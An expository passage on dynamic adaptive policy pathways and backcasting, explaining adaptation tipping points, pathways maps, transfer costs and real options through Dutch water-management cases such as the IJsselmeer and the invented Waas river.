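# Adaptive policy pathways and decision points as an alternative to single-path AI roadmaps

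## Backcasting, deep uncertainty and the origins of adaptive planning

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP) is a method for making long-term plans when nobody can predict the future with confidence. It comes from water management in the Netherlands. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) described it in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* and tried it on the lower Rhine delta. Planners choose a measure for the present, meaning a policy or physical action intended to keep an objective met, and ask under what conditions it will stop working. They then map the measures that could replace it and watch for signs that a switch is due. A roadmap, by contrast, starts from a desired end state and lists one sequence of milestones leading to it. Some plans for artificial intelligence (AI) take this form. Energy policy is part of the history of such roadmaps.

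### Backcasting and the backward chain

Backcasting means describing a desired future and working back from it to the steps needed to reach it. The literature usually traces it to *Energy Strategy*, a 1976 essay by Amory Lovins, then a consultant physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain. Most official projections at the time had the United States using 130 to 170 quadrillion British thermal units of primary energy in 2000, up from about 75, with hundreds of new reactors and coal-fired power stations to supply the growth. Lovins described a future in which the country used about 95 quadrillion in 2000 and gradually less afterwards, with renewable sources meeting virtually all demand by 2025. He started from that goal and asked what the country had to do, and when, to reach it. Lovins argued that planners who extend the present trend one power station at a time make the trend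 come true and never see the alternative.

The essay also contains an early account of what planners now call lock-in, where earlier choices make later alternatives impossible or very costly. According to the essay, committing money, time and infrastructure to large central power stations would make the other path steadily harder to take.

In 1982, the Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the existing method the name "backcasting". In *Futures under glass* (1990), he proposed using it for scenarios 20 to 100 years ahead, on environment and development as well as energy. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, count 753 papers on it up to 2022. They reserve the term for goals that present trends will not reach and that require structural change; ordinary planning is enough when existing structures can deliver the goal. One of their examples starts from the goal of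 cutting greenhouse gas emissions from Swedes' transport by 63 per cent between 2018 and 2035, and works out what travel and freight would then have to look like.

Working back from a goal produces a list of things that must happen first. If the planner keeps only one route, the list becomes a backward chain, a fixed sequence of milestones in which each is needed for the next. For example, a student who wants to become a doctor must go to medical school, which requires a pass in the entrance exam, which in turn requires a chemistry course. If the college drops the course, the student has no plan left, even though an evening class or a school abroad might have led to the same profession.

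A longer chain of steps is also less likely to succeed. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, given that the steps before it succeeded, three steps all succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and ten steps about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A second route at any step improves the odds, unless the same obstacle blocks both.

Backcasting does not have to produce a single fixed sequence of steps. Lovins left the details of the 2025 energy system open, and liked neighbourhood hot-water tanks partly because solar collectors, wind-driven heat pumps, a factory or a geothermal well could all heat them later. Kishita and colleagues point out that studies since then differ in whether they develop one vision or several. Some put most of their effort into describing the future and rather little into the route to it. In a study of the future of Europe's fresh waters, Kok, van Vliet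 and colleagues (2011) combined backcasting with exploratory scenarios, which describe several widely different futures.

Backcasting and adaptive planning have since moved closer together. *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning*, a review of ten cases in Africa, Europe and North America, recommends that backcasting include switches between pathways. In *Identifying transformative decisions*, Ten Harmsen van der Beek, de Winter and colleagues (2025) added backcasting to DAPP. For the southwest of the Netherlands, they explored sequences of measures forwards from the present, traced critical implementation paths backwards from several envisioned futures, and looked for conflicts between the two. They did this because most adaptation so far has been small in scale, while some areas will face decisions as large as changing what the land is used for. A planner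 can therefore start from a goal and avoid the problems of the backward chain by keeping more than one route.

### Deep uncertainty and three kinds of plan

How much trouble a planner faces depends on how well they understand the future. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2015) grades uncertainty by what an analyst can still do about it. At Level 1, the analyst admits some doubt and checks whether small changes in the inputs alter the result. At Level 2, the analyst can describe the doubt statistically, for instance as a forecast with a confidence interval. At Level 3, the analyst can list several plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them. At Level 4, the analyst knows only that the future is unknown.

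Walker equates Level 4 with deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep, by this definition, when experts have no answer to at least one of three questions, or when the people who must decide together dispute the answer:

- which models describe how the parts of the system interact;
- which probabilities to give to the important quantities in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The scale and the definition do not match perfectly. People may understand a river very well and still disagree about whether farms or wetlands should have its water. That disagreement alone makes the uncertainty deep under the definition.

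The scenarios that Haasnoot and colleagues used for the Rhine delta covered a wide range of futures. By 2100 the sea might rise by 35 centimetres or by 85. The Dutch population, then 16 million, might fall to 12 million or grow to 24 million. Summer rainfall might increase by about 3 per cent or drop by 19 per cent, so a water manager could not tell whether to prepare for wetter or drier summers.

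Planners have responded to this sort of problem with three kinds of plan. An optimal plan is designed to perform best in the one future considered most likely, which is often an extension of past trends. A static robust plan is also fixed, but gives acceptable results in most of the futures the planners considered. An adaptive plan commits planners to some actions now and specifies how later actions will depend on events.

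A town that needs a dike could plan for sea-level rise in three ways. Under an optimal plan, it builds for its best guess of the rise, say 60 centimetres. Under a static robust plan, it builds for 85 centimetres straight away. Under an adaptive plan, it builds for 40 centimetres, on foundations wide enough to carry a taller dike. It also keeps the strip of land behind the dike free of houses and decides in advance how far the sea must rise before it starts the next stage.

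The optimal plan is the cheapest of the three if the guess is right. But Walker warns that small departures from the expected future can quickly ruin the performance of such plans, and Haasnoot and colleagues borrow a comparison with "dancing on the top of a needle". With the static robust plan, the town need not rely on any future council to finish the job. However, it may pay for height it never uses, and it is still exposed if the sea rises more than in any of the scenarios. Walker therefore thinks static robust plans work best at Level 3, where planners can specify the range of futures reasonably well.

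The case for the adaptive plan assumes that time will reduce deep uncertainty, although, according to Walker, more research today will not remove it. Waiting is then valuable because the town can use what it learns. If the knowledge arrives too late to act on, or a later council has sold the land behind the dike, the town is left with a low dike and the costs of monitoring.

When a static plan fails, policymakers change it, usually ad hoc. Walker finds that they rarely prepare for such changes. This considerably narrows the dispute over adaptive planning, because people will revise their plans anyway and the adaptive planner proposes to do some of that work beforehand.

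### Earlier arguments for plans that can change

Haasnoot and colleagues trace adaptive plans back to 1927, when the American philosopher John Dewey argued that governments should treat policies as experiments, so that they keep learning from experience and adjusting to it. Ecologists and environmental managers began taking up the idea in the 1970s.

An experiment helps little if its result arrives too late to change course. In 1972 the British operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and his colleagues proposed flexibility, in the sense of keeping options open, as an indicator of how robust a strategy is under uncertainty. Suppose planners can see ten acceptable end states, and one first move keeps seven of them within reach while another keeps only two. By this indicator, the move that keeps seven is more robust, even if the other leads straight to the end state that looks best today.

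Writing in 1980 about technologies under development, David Collingridge advised decision makers to prefer decisions they can correct, to monitor effects extensively and to stay flexible, because nobody can foresee all of a technology's side effects. Correctability depends on more than the number of options left open, since a decision may leave many alternatives available in principle and still be very expensive to reverse.

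All of this was advice more than procedure. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a procedure called Assumption-Based Planning and published a full account in 1993. Planners start with an existing plan, identify the assumptions on which it critically depends, and choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor to learn whether the plan still holds. Dewar's group wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following a single plan over the years cannot prove it either, unless a competing plan runs in parallel. The same difficulty applies to testing DAPP.

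In 2001 Walker, with two co-authors, built on these ideas in Adaptive Policymaking, which later took the name Dynamic Adaptive Planning. Walker describes five design steps:

1. Planners set the objectives and constraints, and define what would count as success.
2. They assemble a basic plan and write down the conditions it needs in order to work.
3. They look for ways in which the plan could fail, or could do better than expected, and take some protective action at once.
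4. They choose signposts and, for each, a trigger: the value at which a prepared response is to begin.
5. They prepare the responses, which may include engineering designs and political and financial arrangements, and keep them in reserve.

Researchers explored the approach for airports, road pricing, magnetic levitation trains and floods. But a planner who followed its steps still ended up with one basic plan. Haasnoot and colleagues found that the approach gave no clear guidance on how to identify a plan's weak points or how to sequence later actions. It also didn't help planners decide when to insure against a danger now and when only to watch for it.

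### New climate scenarios and the Dutch method

Dutch water managers came to adaptive planning through a more practical problem. Two-thirds of the Netherlands is vulnerable to flooding from the sea or large rivers, and the country's water plans were based on national climate scenarios. When new scenarios appeared in 2006, regulations had to change and officials had to update every existing strategic plan that used the old ones, even though the dikes and pumps could withstand as much as they had the year before. Another set of scenarios would require the same work again, so the national government wanted a way of planning that depended less on any particular set.

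Researchers responded by reversing the order of the analysis. They started with how much change a policy can absorb before it misses its objective, rather than projecting how the climate may change by a given year and then checking whether the policy can cope. The point at which the policy starts to miss its objective is called the adaptation tipping point, a concept that Kwadijk and colleagues applied to the Netherlands in 2010. Planners still need scenarios to estimate when that point will arrive, so that they can decide when to start building. If a barrier can cope with one metre of sea-level rise, new scenarios may shift the expected date of failure by decades, but the limit is still one metre.

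Dutch politics was moving in a similar direction. The government established the Second Delta Commission in 2007, and its advice led to a Delta Act and a long-term Delta Programme. The programme's chair, Wim Kuijken, said in 2010 that its new way of planning meant "keeping options open and avoiding 'lock-in'".

Haasnoot and another group of co-authors meanwhile extended the idea of tipping points. When a measure reaches its tipping point, another has to replace it, and the replacement may later reach a tipping point of its own. A sequence of measures linked this way is a pathway. The group's approach, Adaptation Pathways, drew many pathways in one picture, so that a planner could see where they branched and where they ended. Unlike Adaptive Policymaking, it gave decision makers no guidance on how to turn the picture into a plan.

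The 2013 paper combined the two approaches, and its authors included leading contributors to both. They applied the combined method to the area around the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. They made many simplifying assumptions and presented the case only as an illustration and a first tentative test. Adaptation Pathways provided the map of alternative sequences of actions, which was checked against many scenarios of how conditions might develop over time. Adaptive Policymaking added a way to turn a preferred route into a working plan, with protective actions, monitoring and responses prepared in advance.

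## Adaptation tipping points: when a measure stops being good enough

A planner who expects to replace measures over time needs to know how much change each can take. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change and sea level rise* (2010), Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues studied this for three tasks of Dutch water management: flood defence, drinking water supply and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour.

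An adaptation tipping point is the condition under which a measure no longer meets its stated objective. It depends on the objective as much as on the measure, so a dike's tipping point changes if the safety standard becomes stricter.

Kwadijk and colleagues found that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there. Policymakers also found it useful to see uncertainty expressed as the length of time the existing strategy would remain effective.

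### From a condition to a date

Scenarios turn the condition into a date. Suppose a measure holds up to condition c, such as a certain rise in sea level, and that in scenario s the sea follows the path xₛ(t) over time. The measure's sell-by date in that scenario is the first moment at which the path exceeds c:

Tₛ = min { t : xₛ(t) > c }

A hypothetical storm barrier meets its safety standard until the sea has risen 50 centimetres above its 2000 level. If the sea rises steadily and reaches 85 centimetres above that level by 2100, the barrier stops meeting the standard in about 2059 (50 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 59 years). If the sea rises steadily but reaches only 35 centimetres by 2100, it passes the same 50-centimetre limit in about 2143 (50 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 143 years), 84 years later.

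The date is also much harder to estimate accurately when the sea rises slowly. If both scenarios overstate the rise by 5 centimetres per century, the earlier date is off by less than four years and the later one by about 24. An error of 24 years does less harm, though, when the barrier has more than a century left.

When a measure stops being good enough also depends on how the change is spread over time. Suppose the rise in sea level still reaches 85 centimetres by 2100, but grows with the square of time, slowly at first and then faster. The barrier then lasts until about 2077, 18 years longer than under the steady rise. Planners therefore need scenarios that describe how conditions develop from year to year, which the literature calls transient scenarios, rather than just a figure for 2100.

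Some plans state their limits without dates. *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation* (Valente and Pinho, 2025) describes the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for tidal flooding in London, whose thresholds are water levels. In one of the plan's options, a rise of 20 centimetres calls for raising small defences. At 60 centimetres, operators would turn the gates of the Thames Barrier beyond their normal closed position, and at 90 centimetres engineers would improve the barrier itself. If the sea rises faster than expected, these steps come sooner but in the same order. AI companies' capability thresholds are likewise levels of ability without dates.

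### The IJsselmeer case

Haasnoot and colleagues needed a testable objective before they could look for tipping points around the IJsselmeer. The Dutch water ministry's goal of giving users the right amount of water, at the right time and place and at a socially acceptable cost, was too vague to test a measure against, so the researchers wrote their own definition of success. Over the next 100 years there should be no floods, and water shortages should be no more frequent than at present, about once in ten years. The plan should also have no negative impact on nature, because European Union directives protect water quality and habitats.

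The dates come from two scenarios. In Crowd, the climate warms by 1°C and winter precipitation increases by 3.6 per cent. In Warm, the temperature rises by 2°C by 2100 and winters become 14.2 per cent wetter, but summers become much drier. Farmers then need more water for irrigation, and water managers need more fresh water to flush out salt, which seeps up through the ground and enters the waterways near Rotterdam from the sea.

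To compare such different demands, the analysts expressed them in centimetres of lake level. Earlier modelling for 2050 and 2100 had estimated how much lake water the country would need in an average, a dry and an extremely dry year. The analysts had no model results for measures that reduce demand, so the regional water boards helped estimate the effects of those measures. The analysts then assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a constant rate.

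On these assumptions, the existing plan would probably suffice for about 30 years, and improvements to the current system would add about 10 more. Larger changes would last longer, as some of the paper's estimates show:

| Measure | Estimated sell-by date |
|---|---|
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with the existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 |
| Manage water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
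| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods with the existing infrastructure | 2060–2070 |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring and adapt the infrastructure | 2070–2090 |
| Let the lake fall to −0.8 m in dry periods and adapt the infrastructure | 2100 |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring and adapt the infrastructure | After 2100 |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 |

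These dates soon changed. By the time the paper appeared, newer model results suggested that the existing plan might last about 50 years if the country accepted a shortage once in ten years. The extra 20 years or so came from better modelling, which shows that analysts can be wrong about the limit c as well as about the scenarios. Planners can easily state the height at which the sea overtops a wall, but they need a model to estimate how much summer drought a national water system can absorb, and they have to revise that estimate as the model improves.

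When a plan has several objectives, a measure has a tipping point for each, and its sell-by date is when it reaches the first of them. At the lake, a higher water level provides more fresh water but would drown shallows that many species depend on. The highest lake level in the table might therefore meet the water target beyond 2100 but miss the nature target from the start, unless managers built new shallow zones and islands.

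### Finding a tipping point

In a bottom-up approach, analysts decide what outcome would be unacceptable, then vary the conditions until the measure no longer prevents it. For the hypothetical barrier, they could raise the sea level in a computer model one centimetre at a time until the barrier misses its standard. Engineers or residents can also identify the limit from experience. Analysts then use scenarios to estimate when conditions could reach that limit.

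When several conditions matter at once, the limit is a combination of values, and finding it takes more computing. *Describing adaptation tipping points in coastal flood risk management* (2018) studied a case in Australia using robust decision making, a technique that tests policies against a very large number of possible futures. From these futures, it identified a small set of conditions that would make coastal flooding unacceptable.

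Published climate projections often do not fit this approach because they describe the hazard in a chosen year and leave out the defences. *The timing of decreasing coastal flood protection due to sea-level rise* (Hermans, Malagón-Santos and colleagues) instead projects when extreme sea levels will become more frequent by given amounts, relative to the estimated protection at each place. A coastal town can use such a date more easily than a figure for 2100 that doesn't account for its sea wall.

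A top-down analysis starts with scenarios. Analysts simulate a measure year by year in each of many futures and record when it first fails, which gives a range of dates. Researchers did this with 30 futures of an invented river, the Waas. Haasnoot and colleagues think the dates need only be roughly right, and that a planner can work with a tipping point that arrives within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. This approach suits problems such as the IJsselmeer, where rain, river flow, salt and farming all change together and no single scale can represent them. But it gives up some of the independence from scenarios that made tipping points attractive, because analysts have to rerun the analysis for each new set of scenarios.

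Natural variation complicates both approaches. One unusually dry summer could push a river below its target level in 2030 even if the climate had hardly changed, and the formula would then give 2030 as the sell-by date. Analysts can avoid this by allowing for variation in the objective. They might count a measure as failed only after several bad years in a row, or set a tolerable frequency of shortages, as in the IJsselmeer target of one in ten years.

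Sometimes nobody can put a number on the limit. A group of farmers and officials may still agree that a reservoir would cope with more drought than a ban on garden sprinklers. Judging that one measure would last longer than another is enough to put them in a sensible order, but not to decide when to start building.

### Climate tipping points, triggers and opportunities

In climate science, "tipping point" usually refers to a change in nature. Van Ginkel (2020) describes how small changes in climate can tip an ecosystem into a different state that is hard to reverse. An adaptation tipping point need not be so abrupt. Once the sea has risen 51 centimetres, the invented barrier still closes and stops most storms, but it no longer gives the protection the standard requires.

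Pfenninger, Werners and colleagues (2011), in *Report on review of cross-sectoral impact of decisions and types of problems*, preferred the term "adaptation crossroads" to avoid this confusion. They note that sea level or annual snowfall can bring people to a crossroads without reaching a tipping point itself. Their concept is a little different because it marks the point where the kind of decision changes. For example, a coastal authority might stop debating how high to build its dikes and begin debating how far to retreat. This could happen while higher dikes were still technically feasible, if the public came to think they cost too much.

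A trigger starts a prepared response, so it normally has to come before the tipping point. If a replacement for the barrier takes decades to build, waiting for 50 centimetres of sea-level rise would leave the council too little time, so it might need to set its trigger at 30. The trigger can also measure a different quantity from the tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest monitoring the area of farmland and the crops grown there as a sign of changing demand for water, because these change slowly and are easy to monitor.

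Planners can also look for opportunity tipping points, the conditions under which a measure first becomes feasible or attractive, perhaps because its price has fallen or a pilot project has succeeded. These opportunities may not last. *Opportunity windows accelerate action and expand options for climate adaptation in Europe* (Di Fant, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 past, present and future periods in which European authorities could adapt more easily. It traces these windows to maintenance, resources, policy, public values and innovation.

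Ageing infrastructure opens some of the windows. Across Europe, 59 dams are past the end of their expected life, and an owner who must rebuild a dam anyway can build it for a different climate. In Bergen, Norway, inner barriers against the sea would be most cost-effective if built by 2059, assuming high emissions. Disasters can also open windows. After extreme weather in the early 2000s, Sweden and the United Kingdom changed their policies and institutions. Italy's attempts to write a national adaptation strategy failed, and it did not have one until 2015. The Italian case suggests that missing a window may only delay a measure, though the delay can be long.

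Planners should also look for opportunities, not only for failure. According to *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation*, the present Dutch policy of embankments and sand for the coast could continue for at least several centuries. The paper also relays the argument that the policy should change sooner because other combinations of measures might perform better, cost less and bring more side benefits. A tipping point marks the latest moment to leave a measure, but it is not in itself a reason to keep a mediocre one until then.

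### When the objective is vague

The whole analysis depends on somebody having stated a measurable objective. This is awkward for a method meant for deep uncertainty, which by definition includes cases where people cannot agree on how to value outcomes. In *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (2017), Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, who worked on the Thames and Dutch programmes, pass on a related warning from other researchers that such approaches presuppose governments able and willing to pursue clearly defined goals.

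Dutch flood defence fits the assumption unusually well. For each area enclosed by a ring of dikes, the law sets an acceptable yearly probability of a critical water level, such as 1 in 1,250. Fresh water was a harder case, as the ministry's loose wording shows.

Haasnoot and colleagues accept that judging success requires quantitative targets and that policymakers sometimes deliberately keep theirs vague. They propose that analysts try several targets and show what difference each makes, which may help people discuss which one is appropriate.

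This can work even if the participants never agree. Suppose one party on the council wants the standard that the barrier can meet until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and another would accept a looser standard that the barrier can meet until the rise reaches 70. In the faster of the two steady scenarios, the barrier fails the first standard in about 2059 and the second in about 2082. If a replacement takes ten years to build, neither party needs construction to start before about 2049. Until then, both can support monitoring the sea and keeping the site free, and they can leave the choice of standard to a later council.

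The reply is weaker when people disagree about what to measure. Around the IJsselmeer, a farmer might count water shortages and a conservationist the area of shallow water. Analysts can calculate a tipping point date for each of them, but not which date should guide policy. The reply also doesn't deal with a government that prefers a vague target because a precise one would show when its policy had failed. Such a government can also extend a measure's life by relaxing the target. If the country decided to tolerate a water shortage every five years instead of every ten, the existing plan would last longer without anyone storing or saving more water.

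## Pathways maps: sequences, switches and closed options

Once planners know how much change each measure can withstand, they can work out which measures could follow it. A pathways map is a diagram of the possible sequences, drawn like a metro map. Planners use it to see what they have to choose soon, what can wait, and which choices would close off others.

### Building and reading a map

In outline, planners build a map in six steps:

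1. They list candidate measures, drawing on people who see the problem differently.
2. They find each measure's tipping point and drop the measures that achieve little.
3. They join each measure to those that could take over when it fails.
4. They strike out sequences that are impossible or pointless.
5. They score the remaining routes on costs, benefits and side effects.
6. They choose a few preferred routes. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest two to four, reflecting different outlooks.

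Some sequences can easily be ruled out. A town that has raised its dike by a metre gains nothing from switching later to a plan that would have raised it by only half a metre. Other sequences depend on choices about a different problem. At the IJsselmeer, for example, the choice of flood measure affects which drought measures make sense. As the sea rises, managers could let the lake rise too, behind higher dikes, so that water still drains to the sea by gravity. This would also provide extra water for droughts. Alternatively, they could hold the lake at its present level with very large pumps, but engineers would then have to adapt the water inlets and shipping locks so that the country could draw on the lake in a drought.

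On the map, each measure has a horizontal line. Time, or a changing condition such as sea level, runs from left to right. A line ends at a short vertical bar, called a terminal, where the measure reaches its tipping point. Circles are transfer stations, where planners can switch to another measure. A dashed stretch means that the route is available only in some scenarios. Some maps have a separate time axis for each scenario, because measures reach their tipping points sooner if the climate changes faster.

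Every route on the map meets the objective, so the routes differ only in their costs and other effects. The comparison with a metro is limited because planners, unlike passengers who take the wrong line, cannot return to where they started. A council can demolish a barrier it regrets, but it does not recover the money or the years. The map also makes a switch look instantaneous, although planners have to allow time to build the next measure.

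Planners often draw a first map from expert judgement, for instance in a workshop, and use computer models later to check the tipping points.

### The Waas river

Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) work through the whole procedure on the Waas, the invented river mentioned earlier. Ships carry farm produce and industrial goods along it to a port, but in dry spells the water is too shallow for them. Low water had stopped traffic for an average of 29 days a year over the previous 25 years. The target was to keep stoppages below 2 per cent of the year, or about seven days, and a policy failed once it had missed that target four years in a row.

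The researchers simulated 30 futures from 2000 to 2100. They took three climates (no change, moderate change, and severe change with much drier summers) and ran each with ten artificial weather series to allow for natural variation. The current policy failed in 2003, about four years in, in all three climates. This is hardly surprising when the average year already had four times the permitted number of lost days. They then tested four measures, with these median results:

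| Measure | Cost | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the 6,000-tonne ships with small ones of 300 tonnes | €40 million | After 2100 |
| Replace them with medium ships of 3,000 tonnes | €40 million | 2004 |
| Dredge the river bed on a small scale | €15,000–20,000 a year | 2082 in the severe climate, after 2100 in the others |
| Dredge it on a large scale | €180,000–220,000 a year | After 2100 |

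The resulting map has nine pathways. Small ships and large-scale dredging last the whole century in every future, so each forms a pathway by itself. Three pathways start with small-scale dredging, then switch to small ships, large-scale dredging, or medium ships alongside the existing dredging. The other four start with medium ships and have to switch almost at once.

The researchers recommend starting with small-scale dredging. It would cost less than €2 million by 2082, and in the two milder climates the planners might never need anything else. In the severe climate, they would have most of the century to choose between three successors. Even if they eventually spent €40 million on ships, that sum due in 80 years is worth less than €4 million today at a 3 per cent discount rate.

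The researchers compared the routes using a scorecard, a table that rates each route on each criterion. More pluses under costs mean a more expensive route. In the severe climate, the main contenders scored as follows.

| Pathway | Costs | Benefits | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ships at once | +++ | + | 0 |
| Small-scale dredging, then small ships or added medium ships | +++ | 0 | − |
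| Small-scale dredging, then large-scale dredging | + | + | −−− |
| Large-scale dredging at once | ++ | + | −−− |

On these marks alone, buying small ships at once looks better than dredging first and changing the fleet later, because it costs the same, brings more benefit and has no harmful side effects. The reasons to dredge first are therefore to postpone the expense and keep a choice open. The cheapest route, with two stages of dredging, has the worst mark for side effects, and people who care most about the river's wildlife might well reject it. A scorecard shows these trade-offs, but somebody still has to decide how much each column matters.

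### Lock-in and transfer costs

According to Haasnoot and colleagues, two of the nine routes lock the planner in: immediately buying small ships and immediately starting large-scale dredging. The ships are a clear example, because the €40 million would be spent within the first few years, and if the climate then changed little, dredging for no more than €2 million over the century would have been enough. Large-scale dredging seems a weaker example, because the river authority pays for it year by year and could cut back. Its main fault is that the authority would pay about ten times as much as it needed to until late in the century.

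Lock-in is often a matter of degree, and transfer costs are a way to measure it. These are the costs of moving from one measure to the next, on top of the price of the next measure itself. Planners may have to demolish an old structure, for example, or buy out people who have settled behind it. If measure i starts after tᵢ years, costs Cᵢ and has a transfer cost of Kᵢ, the present cost of a pathway at discount rate r is

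Σ (Cᵢ + Kᵢ) / (1 + r)^tᵢ

Suppose a town will eventually need both a low dike, which costs 50, and a wider river bed, which costs 80. It can build one now and the other in 40 years. If it starts with the dike, people will build houses on the land behind it, and widening the river later will mean moving both the houses and the dike. That would cost 40 at today's values, but the land becomes more valuable by 2 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the two orders compare as follows:

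| | Dike first | Wider river first |
|---|---|---|
| Works now | 50 | 80 |
| Works in 40 years, discounted | 25 | 15 |
| Moving houses and dike, discounted | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 102 | 95 |

Without the transfer cost, starting with the dike would be much cheaper, at 75 against 95. The transfer cost reverses the ranking because it grows almost as fast as discounting reduces it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, starting with the dike would again be cheaper, at about 74 against 87. Haasnoot and colleagues likewise report that transfer costs can make a pathway much less attractive, and that the result is particularly sensitive to the discount rate and the timing of the tipping point.

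The same reversal occurs in a simplified model of the Waal, the Dutch river that the Waas resembles. Over 40 years, a low dike is the best investment. Over 80 years, which is long enough to include a switch, widening the river a little first and adding the dike later is better. A 40-year appraisal leaves out the cost of switching, which the town could reduce by keeping the land behind the dike free of houses, as in the adaptive plan described earlier.

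### Searching for pathways by computer

Four measures are few enough to arrange by hand. Researchers have considered 20 for floods on the Waas, including higher dikes, wider channels, floating houses and earlier evacuation. These make 6,840 sequences of three. If planners can also choose one of three flood sizes as the signal for each of the two switches, there are more than 61,000 possible pathways, which is too many to arrange without a computer. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU* (decision making under deep uncertainty), give another reason to use computers, which is that experiments have shown that people reason poorly about systems with feedback and delays.

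One technique is many-objective robust optimisation. The analyst keeps goals such as cost and safety separate instead of adding them into one score, and tests every candidate pathway in many futures. A program starts with random pathways, discards the poor ones, and makes new ones by combining and altering the rest. It keeps a pathway unless another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose one pathway costs 100 and allows flood damage of 50, while another costs 80 and allows damage of 70. The program keeps both, because each is better on one goal. It discards a third that costs 110 and allows damage of 60, because the first is better on both.

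In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) ran such a search for ways to manage flooding on the Waas. They looked for pathways whose casualties, damage and cost each had a low average and a small spread. The program simulated 1,000 pathways in 200 futures each and kept 11. Cheaper pathways generally protected people less, but a few protected them almost as well as the most expensive ones at a much lower average cost. The cost of those few varied more from one future to another.

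Penalizing variation in cost can put flexible plans at a disadvantage. Suppose a fixed plan costs 100 in every future, while a flexible one costs 40 in half of the futures and 100 in the other half. If they protect people equally well, the flexible plan is at least as good in every future. The search would still keep the fixed plan because its cost doesn't vary. Analysts could avoid this by counting only costs above some limit as a failure.

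The same paper compares the search with Robust Decision Making, the testing technique from the Australian coastal study. The analysts used this technique to improve a plan step by step. They began with 5,000 futures with no new measures. Flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of these, and severe climate change combined with urban growth accounted for 91 per cent of them. The analysts tried measures that might help in those conditions, looked for where the improved plans still failed, and tried again. After 14 policies and 70,000 runs, they had one adaptive plan, which was to raise the dikes now and raise them further if the river showed signs of severe climate change.

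None of the 11 pathways was better or worse than this plan on every count. The search had missed the plan, despite using nearly three times as many runs, because the analysts had let the program switch measures only after a flood of a given size. The plan, which came from Robust Decision Making, used an earlier sign of change. A computer search is therefore thorough only within the options and rules that people give it.

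Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, since the search produces a varied set of pathways and Robust Decision Making better shows which combinations of conditions cause problems. This seems right, although a single invented river cannot show which method produces better plans, and all three authors had helped to develop DAPP. *Designing Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways using Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Kwakkel and Haasnoot, 2017) applies the combination to the IJsselmeer, looking for pathways that balance fresh water supply, flood risk and the use of space around the lake.

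### Decision trees, real options and scenarios

A pathways map looks like a decision tree, since later choices depend on earlier ones in both, but analysts usually put probabilities on the branches of a decision tree. Suppose a town can build a high dike for €100 million or a low one for €60 million. If the sea rose fast, the town would have to raise the low dike for another €60 million. If the probability of a fast rise is p, the expected cost of starting with the low dike is 60 + 60p million euros, ignoring discounting, so it is cheaper on average if p is below two-thirds.

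A pathways map can include both routes without a value for p, which is useful when experts cannot agree on one. But the map does not show which route to take, so the council has to judge whether a chance to save €40 million is worth the risk of paying €20 million extra.

Real options analysis also uses probabilities, and it puts a price on waiting. In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something later without any duty to do so. A city that could build a flood barrier has a similar right, and may do better to hold on to it until it knows more. Truong, Malavasi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal dynamic climate adaptation pathways*, applied this idea to New York City. They modelled average sea level W as a trend with random movements around it:

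dW = μ dt + σ dB

Here μ is the expected change per year, σ is the size of the uncertainty, and B is a random process called Brownian motion. Using estimates of flood losses, they calculated how much a project would be worth at each level of high water, α. The city should build when α reaches a threshold α*, at which

Φ(α*) = V(α*) − I

V is the value of the project, I is its cost, and Φ is the value of keeping the option to build later. Below the threshold, waiting is worth more than building.

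In DAPP, planners switch because a measure has failed to meet its objective, whereas in real options analysis they switch when doing so is economically worthwhile, which could be long before or well after that failure.

Truong and colleagues also compared whole sequences of measures. Some "soft" measures (a category that includes flood-proofing buildings) were worth adopting at once when judged separately. But an analysis of all the measures together showed that it could be better to build hard defences such as barriers and dikes first. The best first step can therefore depend on what comes after it, which supports the case for planning in pathways. In 2019, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel had criticised applications of real options analysis for ignoring this kind of dependence, a gap the New York study fills.

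Truong and colleagues complain that planners usually choose adaptation pathways by qualitative methods that can be strongly subjective. Their method is more explicit, but it needs values for μ and σ. If experts disagree about how fast the sea will rise, they will disagree about those values and therefore about the best sequence. Analysts can repeat the calculation with several values, but if the answer changes, they must still choose without an agreed probability. A pathways map is more useful until people broadly accept the probabilities, after which real options analysis is more useful for comparing a few routes.

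A scenario describes conditions that planners do not control, such as rainfall or population growth, while a pathways map shows the actions they could take. Kwakkel and Haasnoot treat each model run as a what-if experiment rather than a prediction. A council with ten scenarios but no map would not know which measure to start with or what that measure would rule out.

### Keeping the map small enough to use

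A pathways map can stay small enough to use even when its measures could be combined in many ways. The four measures against low water on the Waas could form 64 sequences if planners used between one and four of them in any order, but the finished map has only nine routes. Much of the reduction comes from the tipping points. Half of the 64 sequences start with small ships or large-scale dredging. Those two measures last the whole century, so there is no need to plan what would follow them, and the 32 sequences reduce to two.

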